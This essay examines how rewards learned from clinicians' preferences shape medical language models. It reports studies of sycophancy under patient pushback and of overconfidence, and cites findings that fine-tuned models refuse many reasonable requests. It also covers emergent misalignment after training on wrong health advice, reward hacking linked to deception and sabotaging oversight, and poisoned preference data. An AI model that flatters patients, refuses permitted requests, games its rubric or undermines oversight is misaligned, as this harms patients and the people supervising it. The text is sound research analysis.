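In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness was highest before training. When the team repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it fell to 50.3 by the first checkpoint and ended at 35.3. Coverage was meant to rise in exchange, but a developer who cared mainly about appropriateness would have done best to keep the untrained model. Clinicians choosing between checkpoints should therefore also see the untrained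 model's answers, without knowing which ones they are.

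## When clinicians' approval differs from what is good for the patient

Even if a developer fixes the problems with the judge and the rubric, so that the reward predicts exactly how clinicians would judge any answer, a model trained on it could still give advice that is bad for patients. The clinicians who supply the judgements don't see what happens to the patient afterwards. They work in a particular specialty and country, they may weigh risks differently from the people who live with them, and they may share mistaken beliefs about some groups of patients. A more accurate reward reproduces these problems more closely.

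### Judging advice before anyone knows the result

If the clinician was wrong to prefer Answer B, the preference pair contains no information that could correct the error, and other doctors with the same training would probably have made the same choice.

Developers rely on clinicians' approval because data on patient outcomes is slow and expensive to collect. Suppose 2% of patients like the father come to serious harm if the family reads Answer A, and 1% if it reads Answer B. A trial would need about 2,300 patients for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it would compare only those two answers. A clinician can give an opinion on them in a minute.

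Doctors also have their own reasons for approving of an answer. One of the orthopaedic surgeons who worked with Nagar and colleagues liked exhaustive answers because "missing something is medical negligence, and the doctor can face charges". One of the family doctors saw exhaustiveness as a fault, and thought it unwise to send patients for as many tests as possible when resources are limited. This doctor wanted the model to give the answer at the start, highlight the crucial tests and list the rest as optional.

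Both positions are sensible, but neither doctor is thinking only of the patient. The surgeon is also thinking of legal trouble, and the family doctor of the hospital's budget. A needless scan can also hurt the patient directly, for example by finding a harmless lump that leads to a biopsy.

### What an average hides

The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B's long answers to GPT-5's shorter ones about 86% of the time, and the family doctors preferred them 48% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 1.8 and −0.1, where a positive number favors the long answers. If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from each group, the long answers win 67% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.7.

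If surgeons strongly preferred long answers and family doctors had no real preference, a reward model trained on both groups' choices would give long answers almost exactly the same lead as if every doctor had a two-thirds chance of preferring them. The reward wouldn't distinguish between these two cases. A language model trained on it would write long answers for everybody, even though nobody had decided that family doctors should get the surgeons' style.

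Two doctors per group are too few to show that specialty caused the difference, and the two explanations above came from one doctor each.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, offer some evidence against a large specialty effect. They sorted the questions into 26 specialties and found no two with significantly different rates of disagreement. They also analysed the marks from 186 physicians in HealthBench's published file. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement.

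This is good evidence that few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient. It is much weaker evidence about whether surgeons and family doctors want different things. The 26 specialties are those of the questions, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each doctor's specialty from the questions he or she had marked, and they acknowledge that this made their test of specialty weak. A surgeon who marks long answers up and short ones down could also have an ordinary average, in which case the preference would be included in the 81.8%.

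They found that physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect is small, accounting for only around 3% of the variation in disagreement. A plausible explanation is that doctors fill in the missing details from their own practice.

Clinicians' preferences can vary with seniority, even within a single specialty. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, with answers by the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. Consultants preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents, the most junior group, in 67%. The overall rate was 52.7%, close to an even split.

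Taking majority votes would widen this gap. If every case divided the doctors in those proportions, a majority of three residents would choose AMIE's answer 75% of the time, and a majority of three consultants only 30%. A reward model trained on the residents' votes would therefore favour AMIE's answers, while one trained on the consultants' votes would disfavour them. Junior doctors are usually easier to recruit, so a developer who hired whoever was available could end up with the residents' reward model.

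The consultants aren't necessarily right. When all the raters scored the answers on separate qualities, they judged AMIE's choice of tests appropriate or very appropriate 88.7% of the time, against 56.0% for the human author's. We can't tell from preference labels alone whether the consultants noticed errors that the residents missed or just prefer the way a colleague writes.

### The same question in another country

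Some disagreements have a correct answer that depends on where the patient is. For example, advice to buy a particular medicine is useless in a country where pharmacies don't sell it.

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into Japanese. They used an AI judge to sort the conversations and scoring criteria, and identified some that didn't fit Japan's clinical guidelines, health system or cultural norms. An answer could lose points under those criteria for being correct in Japan.

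Translation doesn't fix this, so *JHealthBench-L* (2026) had physicians adapt the criteria. A language model drafted the changes, and the physicians had the final say on what to revise, add, delete or reweight. The Japan-specific criteria were one of the main weaknesses of the 18 models tested. The adapted set covers 79 consultations, less than 2% of HealthBench, which suggests that a full version for each country would take a lot of work.

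Recruiting doctors from many countries, as OpenAI did, helps only if the developer records each doctor's country alongside their labels. Otherwise, a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns whichever advice is most common among the raters, and a patient in a country with few raters gets advice meant for another country.

Local practice isn't always a good guide either. The review *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a Chinese benchmark whose developers argue that a single medical standard overlooks traditional Chinese medicine. It also notes that guidelines in conventional medicine differ between regions, and cites work acknowledging that two different answers can each rest on credible evidence. Local drug availability and guidelines are good reasons to change an answer. A remedy's popularity is a reason to discuss it respectfully,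 but it doesn't show that it works.

### What patients want from treatment

Patients and doctors can agree on the facts and still prefer different treatments. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs in which both groups chose between treatments that varied in six features. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, then about how they would take the drug and how often. Doctors and other providers cared least about those last two features.

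A model trained on a reward that comes only from the providers will treat a daily tablet and an occasional injection as nearly interchangeable. But the difference between them may be the most important part of the decision for a patient who hates needles or keeps forgetting tablets.

Patients' priorities differ from their satisfaction with an answer, and satisfaction is a poor guide to medical quality. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared patients' impressions of conversations with an AI tool to clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. It found no significant correlation on any measure after correcting for multiple comparisons. A developer who replaced clinicians' ratings with patients' would therefore train a model towards something quite different.

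In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave physicians' written answers average scores between 2.1 and 2.5 on three measures, while the experts' scores averaged 5.0 on all three. This gap may not reflect a real disagreement, because the experts' scores have a standard deviation of zero. Raters almost never agree that perfectly, so the researchers may have set the physicians' answers at 5 as a baseline. The patients' low scores still suggest that they found the answers lacking.

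The father might already have decided to refuse brain surgery whatever a scan showed. A scan could still be worthwhile, because finding a bleed would be a reason to reverse the effect of his warfarin. But the conversation with him should be different from one with a patient who wants every possible treatment, and a clinician comparing Answers A and B cannot know which kind of patient the father is.

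### Biases that raters share

If most raters underestimate the pain of a particular group of patients, they will prefer answers that underestimate it too, and their agreement will look like reliability. Suppose 70% of doctors pick the less urgent answer for patients from that group when the more urgent one is right. A majority vote of three doctors then picks the wrong answer 78% of the time, so voting makes the bias worse.

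Published measurements of this bias in clinicians' preference labels are hard to find. The closest work is *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes human feedback in general but doesn't measure this bias or focus on doctors. It points out that raters judge examples out of context, while many harms come from how people and institutions use a system. It also warns that feedback from AI models may reduce the harms that matter in Western settings but help less in places with fewer resources.

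Clinicians can catch a model's mistakes about a group of patients. In the *CLR-voyance* study, 66 of the doctors' 387 written comments mentioned the patient's age, and the model had met only 3% of the criteria those comments were attached to. One surgeon complained that the model never considered that a patient was 91. A family doctor found 14 cases in which the model had described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the base model had memorised a case.

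The doctors noticed these errors because the record in front of them contradicted the answer. They would be less likely to notice an error that matched a mistaken belief they all held. To look for such a belief, a developer could write two versions of the father's question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as his name or his job. Two groups of clinicians would then judge the same pair of answers, each group seeing a different version of the question. If clinicians choose the urgent answer less often for one version, the labels contain a bias, and the developer can measure it before training on them. Age and sex are harder to test this way because they sometimes change the right answer.

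### Writing the reward from the rest of the record

One proposed solution is to tie the reward to what happened to the patient next. To do this, Nagar and colleagues had a language model write the questions, reference answers and rubrics from a patient's whole record, while the policy saw only the earlier part. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. The team put each admission's events, including test results, prescriptions and transfers, in chronological order and split them at a random point, usually near the middle. They removed diagnosis codes from the earlier part so that the policy couldn't read the diagnosis from them.

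Each question concerned a diagnosis, a treatment, a procedure or a decision under uncertainty, and had to be answerable from the earlier part alone. At least one later event had to support the reference answer. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points. The language model was instructed to use the later events as a guide but never to mention them in the criteria.

In one example, a patient on a heart unit was taking nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel. The question was which test or procedure would help monitor for heart complications. The reference answer was an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The supporting evidence was that the patient had a troponin test the next morning.

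This method has real advantages over asking doctors to compare answers. The care team had examined the patient and was responsible for the result, and no clinician needs to write or label anything for each new case. The trained model also beat GPT-5 on the team's own test:

| Score on the team's test (%) | CLR-voyance-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.91 | 77.83 |
| Completeness | 80.93 | 59.57 |
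| Accuracy | 80.73 | 69.65 |
| Awareness of context | 86.16 | 82.11 |
| Communication | 90.45 | 93.83 |
| Following instructions | 88.12 | 89.10 |

If the five qualities counted equally, completeness would account for about two-thirds of the lead. CLR-voyance-8B's answers were also nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. Nagar and colleagues say that the reward made the model more likely to list every clinical step, which the surgeon wanted and the family doctor objected to. So the reward still favoured one doctor's preference over the other's, even though it was tied to later events.

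The overall scores are also inconsistent with the paper's results by type of question. CLR-voyance-8B scored between 66.9% on diagnosis and 78.2% on uncertainty, so no average of the four types could reach its overall score of 84.91%. GPT-5's figures have the same problem. The team must have calculated the two sets of scores differently, but the paper doesn't explain how. CLR-voyance-8B leads on all four types, by 2.7 to 8.0 points, so its overall lead is probably real.

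### What the care team did next

Nagar and colleagues call their reward "outcome-grounded", but it is based on treating doctors' decisions, such as ordering a troponin test, rather than on what happened to the patient as a result. A test in the record shows that the team thought it was worth doing, not that it helped. These decisions have the same weaknesses as the opinions of doctors who read an answer. If doctors at that hospital order extra tests because they fear being sued, the rubric will give points for those tests.

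In another published example, about a patient under observation in an emergency department, the supporting event is even weaker evidence. The reference answer recommends a focused assessment, targeted tests and monitoring. The event meant to support it is the patient's discharge, which is compatible with nearly any sensible plan. Three of the rubric's ten criteria, worth 20 of the 62 points, concern communication, such as using clinical terminology and numbered points.

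The team also excluded admissions if the patient died or came back to hospital within two years, so that the later events would describe successful care. This is a serious problem because it can hide the harm a decision causes. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients on blood thinners who have bumped their heads, sends them all home without a scan, and 20 die or return with a bleed. After the exclusion, all of the remaining records show patients who went home without a scan and did well. A reward built from those records would favour skipping the scan.

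The exclusion probably also removes many of the oldest and sickest patients, who are the most likely to be readmitted. That may partly explain why the model gave age so little weight, although nobody has tested this.

Even with the deaths put back in, a naive reward would wrongly count treatment as a cause of death, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively and sicker patients die more often. To measure a decision's effect, researchers need to compare similar patients who received different care, ideally assigned at random, and a single patient's record can't provide that comparison.

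The doctors' assessments may not provide an independent check. The paper describes rating screens with a panel on every page showing the patient's later events, but elsewhere it says that doctors comparing two answers saw only the earlier part of the record. If they did see the later events, they may have preferred the answer that matched what the hospital had done.

Some later events are much better evidence than others. For example, a blood culture that grows bacteria shows something that was already true of the patient, whatever the doctors believed, while a prescription for antibiotics shows only what they decided. A developer could give more weight to criteria based on findings like the culture, and ask clinicians to review criteria based only on decisions.

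### Learning how much weight to give each side

Templin and colleagues tried to balance patients and doctors explicitly. Their system, PiPrO, predicts an outcome such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed. It doesn't write answers. They generated 10,000 artificial cases and used Llama 3.1, an open language model, to turn two descriptions of each case into lists of numbers. One description gave the community's view and the other the physician's. A very small neural network scores each description, and the system combines the scores:

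$$s = \alpha\, s_{\text{community}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{physician}}$$

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the physician's view counts, to 1, where only the community's does. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, the system starts to adjust α to earn more agreement from simulated raters. The simulated community labels every case but makes random errors. The simulated physicians label only some cases and tend to assume that patients take their medicine.

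The system's average squared error fell from about 0.16 to 0.02. α moved in a sensible direction, falling when the community's labels became noisier and rising when the physicians' labels became more biased, but it often moved too far. When only one group's labels were unreliable, α went nearly to 0 or 1, whereas the predictions were most accurate with α fixed between about 0.4 and 0.6.

The likely reason is simple arithmetic. The reward also uses α to weight each group's agreement with the model. If the community agrees with 90% of the predictions and the physicians with 80%, the reward is roughly

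$$R = 0.9\,\alpha + 0.8\,(1-\alpha) = 0.8 + 0.1\,\alpha$$

The system earns the most approval when α is 1, which means ignoring whichever group agrees with it less, even if that group knows something useful. Templin and colleagues added a mild penalty for extreme values, but it evidently wasn't strong enough.

The simulation involved no real patients or doctors, and it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is disagreement where nobody is mistaken, such as when a patient prefers an injection to a daily tablet. It treats both groups' labels as imperfect copies of one true outcome, so whenever the labels differ, at least one must be wrong. The simulation still shows that a developer shouldn't let a system choose its own balance between two groups by maximising their approval. People should set that balance and be able to explain it.

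### Whose judgement to use for what

Separate rewards for each specialty would stop surgeons' preferences from shaping answers for family doctors, but they would need far more data. Dividing *ClinAlign*'s 7,034 questions evenly among 26 specialties would leave about 270 for each. Many questions also belong to more than one specialty. The question about the father's fall, for example, could reasonably go to emergency doctors, family doctors or haematologists.

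Developers can use fewer resources by training a single reward model that accounts for the setting. They record each rater's specialty, country and seniority alongside the label and give the model the relevant details as input. The same answer can then score differently for a rural clinic and a city hospital. Adding more context to the questions would also help, since missing context is one of the few factors known to increase disagreement.

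Nagar and colleagues suggest letting clinicians control how the model responds. A surgeon could ask for every possibility, and a family doctor could ask for the main answer with optional tests underneath. This makes the choice visible, which an averaged reward doesn't. But this control shouldn't extend to everything, because a user who prefers short answers should still be told to take the father to hospital.

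Patients know their own priorities best, but they have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of people with type 2 diabetes, patients tended to trust AI answers that seemed helpful and responded well to the way they spoke, while physicians worried about what was missing. The two groups didn't rate the same answers, so the study can't measure how often they would disagree. They had similar views on the limits of AI. Patients said they would follow their doctor if the AI disagreed, and one physician was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to the clinic but not for an AI to tell them to change their insulin dose.

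The case for keeping clinicians as the standard for safety is strong, because they can recognise a dangerous omission and the alternatives are worse. Pat

ients' satisfaction doesn't track clinical quality, and hospital records mostly contain other clinicians' decisions. But clinicians have much less authority over which of several safe options a patient should prefer. For cholesterol drugs, a developer could have clinicians decide which treatments are acceptable for a given patient, and then reward the model for asking whether that patient would rather have tablets or injections.

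## Sycophancy, false confidence and wider misbehaviour from a faulty reward

If most clinicians slightly prefer answers that agree with the patient or sound certain, the reward model learns that preference. Training can then make the preference much stronger in the policy than it was in the clinicians.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Suppose the daughter writes, "He only bumped his head, so he'll be fine at home, won't he?" A model that agrees with this false belief to please her is being sycophantic.

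Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes this more common. Say raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then has a lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under the exact solution to the training objective, with β as the strength of the KL penalty,

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$$

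If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. With β at 0.2, training multiplies those odds by about 7.6, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, agreement would have fallen to 3%.

Training may make a model more sycophantic even if clinicians very firmly reject the most dangerous kinds of agreement, as they presumably would. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways to agree with the daughter. Raters prefer each of nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, and prefer the tenth, which tells her to ignore the fall, only 1% of the time. The average reward for agreeing is then slightly below the reward for correcting her, so training that changes the model only very slightly reduces agreement. With β at 0.2, the model almost never gives the tenth answer but gives the other nine more often,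 and it agrees 63% of the time overall.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with the models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

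These weren't medical questions, and the rewards weren't learned from clinicians' preferences. Clinicians should spot a false medical belief more often than other raters, but they can still prefer an answer because it sounds supportive or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. MedArena collects its preferences this way, though nobody has shown that those preferences favour agreement.

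### When users supplied part of the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

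The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

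Clinicians' ratings have an advantage over a thumbs-up from the user because the clinician isn't the person being flattered. If a developer adds rewards from both sources together, a strong enough reward for pleasing users can outweigh the one based on clinicians' ratings and remove that advantage.

### Requests that make no medical sense

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether five models would write false medical claims on request. Each request treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. One asked why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. All five models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so they should have been able to identify the claims as false.

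GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests in the main test, and Llama3-8B went along with 47. Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests with the right explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't scale, because somebody has to know in advance which fact the model needs.

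They then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 cases and Llama3-8B in 70. Their scores on general tests barely changed.

After fine-tuning, the models also refused too many reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini accepted 15 of 20 and Llama3-8B accepted 12, though 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance, partly because the models always explained their refusals, but the explanation, that the request might be unrealistic, was wrong. A model that refuses a quarter of sensible questions also isn't much use to a patient.

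The study blames the models' training to be helpful, including RLHF, but it didn't compare any model before and after that training. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Patients who push back

In newer tests, the patient can argue with the model. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient states an unsafe belief and defends it over five turns. A physician checked the safe position for every case. The table gives average results for 20 models, with invented examples about the father's fall.

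| Turn | What the daughter might say | Answers that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "He'll be fine at home, won't he?" | 5.9% |
| 2 | "He's fallen like this before and was fine." | 58.5% |
| 3 | "Everyone in the family thinks you're overreacting." | 39.0% |
| 4 | "I read an article that says it's safe." | 73.4% |
| 5 | "Just admit that I'm right." | 75.7% |

The drop at the third turn is less encouraging than it looks, because 46.3% of the answers there were noncommittal. Across all five turns, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers and Gemma-3-4B in 67.9%. An explicit instruction to resist pressure lowered the average from about 58% to 44%.

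An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of two people on 100 conversations from one model. It counted an answer as unsafe if the answer gave sound warnings but still supported the belief. The last turn is also an outright demand for agreement, so the 75.7% figure reflects severe pressure that few real conversations will involve. The jump at the second turn worries me more than the final figure, because it is ordinary for a relative to mention a previous fall.

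*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on diagnosis. Each model read a case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. They adopted it most often, 43.0% of the time, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed.

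When patients expressed doubt without naming another illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. That could be sensible if the first diagnosis was poor, but on exam-style cases every model's accuracy fell by between 11 and 32 percentage points when the patient suggested a plausible alternative.

The paper opens with the real case of an elderly man with leukaemia who became convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. By the time he agreed to the treatment it was too late, and he died of his cancer. The case shows how much harm a chatbot can do by agreeing with a patient, though we can't tell from one case how training produced that behaviour.

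Recent models do better but are still sometimes sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's plausible but wrong belief in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally gave in when tested on ten patients' records.

Larger models are not always less sycophantic. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy on medical multiple-choice questions stabilised only in sufficiently large models. But in Joy and Farhan's conversations, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with unsafe beliefs more often than the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

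Medical training also seems to help. MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations where the patient suggested a plausible alternative, compared with 79.2% for Gemma-3-27B, which shares its base model. It accepted an invented illness in 26.2% of conversations, about half the rate of Gemma-3-27B. Neither study shows whether clinicians' preferences contributed to these differences.

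The main risk with rewards learned from clinicians is probably a gap in the data. If clinicians mostly judge first replies, the training data will contain few replies to a patient who argues. The reward model will then have little basis for scoring the second turn, where many of these language models failed.

### Preference pairs that teach disagreement

The same training method can also reduce sycophancy if the preference pairs target it. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese dialogues for autism therapy. When a child answers wrongly in this therapy, the therapist avoids praise, repeats the instruction and offers help. Chatbots tend to accept the mistake or follow the child to a new subject.

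GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of replies that differed by as few words as possible, with one reply in each pair going along with the child. A specialist in autism therapy removed about 9% of the pairs as unsuitable, leaving 912 for training. Lai and colleagues then modified DPO to put more weight on the words that differ. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected reply, including the harmless words it shares with the better one, and the team found that this could make the model's language repetitive.

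A human expert judged the replies of three models on 182 test cases. On average, 33% of replies were free of sycophancy at the start, 61% after fine-tuning on therapy dialogues, 83% after ordinary DPO and 91% with the modified version. The team made the test cases the same way as the training pairs, and language models wrote the children's wrong answers, so results might be worse with real children. The study is still the most direct evidence here that preference training can reduce sycophancy in a clinical setting.

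Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, setting λ to 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference exactly and leave agreement at 20%. They prove that this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty must apply only when the belief is false, because otherwise the model learns to contradict patients who are right. It also needs a program that detects agreement reliably, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

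### Too certain or too cautious

"This is a simple bump" reads better than "this is probably a simple bump, but I can't rule out a bleed". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Clinicians will catch more of the errors, but they may also judge an answer by how it sounds when they can't answer the question themselves.

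If raters choose the firmer wording 60% of the time whether or not the answer is right, the same arithmetic applies as for agreement. The model learns to sound certain on questions it gets wrong as well as those it gets right. This damages calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

Outside medicine, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model was well calibrated on exam questions before later training that included RLHF, and much less so afterwards. In the medical test by Manoranjan and colleagues, models rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis at 4 or 5 out of 5. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 when the patient merely disagreed, and MedGemma-27B abandoned 26.7%. The ratings were somewhat informative, since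 every model abandoned its less confident diagnoses more often. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show where the overconfidence came from.

Rewarding humble language doesn't reliably fix false confidence. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which training for honesty made models add more "unsure" wording. Another study found that confident wording matched correct answers better, mostly because the models got more answers right.

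Where the correct answer is known, a developer can reward calibration directly. Suppose the model states a probability $p$ that its diagnosis is right, and $o$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The reward could be

$$r = 1 - (p - o)^2$$

A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it reports 70% confidence, but only 0.70 if it reports 100%. Clinicians' preferences can't replace this calculation because preference pairs don't include $o$, which records whether the answer was correct.

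Raters can also make a model too cautious, since missing an emergency looks much worse than sending someone to hospital for nothing. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for referring a patient who needs hospital, takes off 1 point for an unnecessary referral, and gives nothing for advice to stay at home. If $q$ is the chance that the patient needs hospital, referral earns more on average when

$$10q - (1-q) > 0$$

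This holds whenever $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. Clinicians may decide this is the right threshold for a head injury. Without the deduction, the threshold falls to zero, and the model gets the most reward by sending everybody to hospital, including people with trivial injuries.

The medical evidence for both errors, excessive caution and missed emergencies, is indirect. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models were too cautious when they refused reasonable requests. Missed emergencies appear in Joy and Farhan's conversations about symptoms, where all 200 cases called for medical attention and the models did worse than on the other two kinds of conversation. Neither study measured referrals before and after training on clinicians' preferences, so we can only infer that a reward learned from those preferences would cause either error. To find out, a developer needs to test the model on both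 urgent and trivial cases.

### Clinicians and conversations about mental health

Clinicians' input can also make a model less harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised on how ChatGPT should respond to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

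OpenAI estimated that responses in real use fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often after the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if they had judged half the responses acceptable. They often disagreed about what makes a good response, but random disagreement can't easily produce a reduction of 39% or more across hundreds of responses.

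These figures are good evidence that the answers improved by clinicians' standards, but much weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the clinicians rather than from other parts of the work. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and GPT-4o was fairly easy to beat on emotional conversations. The estimate for real use avoids the comparison with GPT-4o, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model and measured the result.

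### Wrong health advice and wider misbehaviour

OpenAI has also trained models on deliberately bad health advice to see how else their behaviour would change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. After that training, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

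The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions with wrong answers, and did the same for other subjects, including law and car maintenance. The model trained on each subject then gave malicious or unethical answers to some of 44 test questions. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more of these answers than training on absurdly wrong advice, and training on correct advice led to none. About a quarter of the test questions were about health, so the test partly overlapped in subject with the health training.

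These models learned by imitation. In separate experiments, the team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, cars or code. This also produced significant misalignment for many of these topics, and more in versions of o3-mini that hadn't been through safety training. All the models learned to earn nearly the full reward except the one rewarded for wrong health advice.

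The team proposes that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Giving bad advice is easier for a model that is already imitating such a character, so training strengthens the character, including its other habits. The team's evidence is a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening that pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

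Retraining reversed much of the damage, but the team tested this only on the model trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after 180 steps. These results are encouraging for a developer who discovers the problem, but a model trained on wrong medical advice might not recover as easily.

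A faulty clinician reward is a much milder case than a grader built to reward falsehoods. In the mixed-data experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong and the rest correct. That figure doesn't translate directly into a rate of labelling errors, because a clinician who picks the worse of two sound answers hasn't taught the model anything false. The team's reward-hacking experiment is a closer comparison. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Nobody has shown the same effects in a medical model that learned to exploit a rubric.

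Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations, including some in health care. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of sycophancy and mental health. According to OpenAI, the model improved on other subjects even when this training covered only one. This suggests that a sound medical reward could improve a model's general behaviour, just as a faulty one could harm it.

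### Corrupted preference data

Someone could also deliberately tamper with the judgements to plant unwanted behaviour in a model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which corrupting much less than 25% of the preference data was enough.

The most basic protection is a record of who supplied each label and who has changed it since. Developers can compare each rater with others on shared questions, and ask clinicians who did not label the data to relabel a random sample. They can also keep a trusted set of pairs separate and test the reward model on it after every new batch. Wang and colleagues advise checking the data used near the end of training most carefully.

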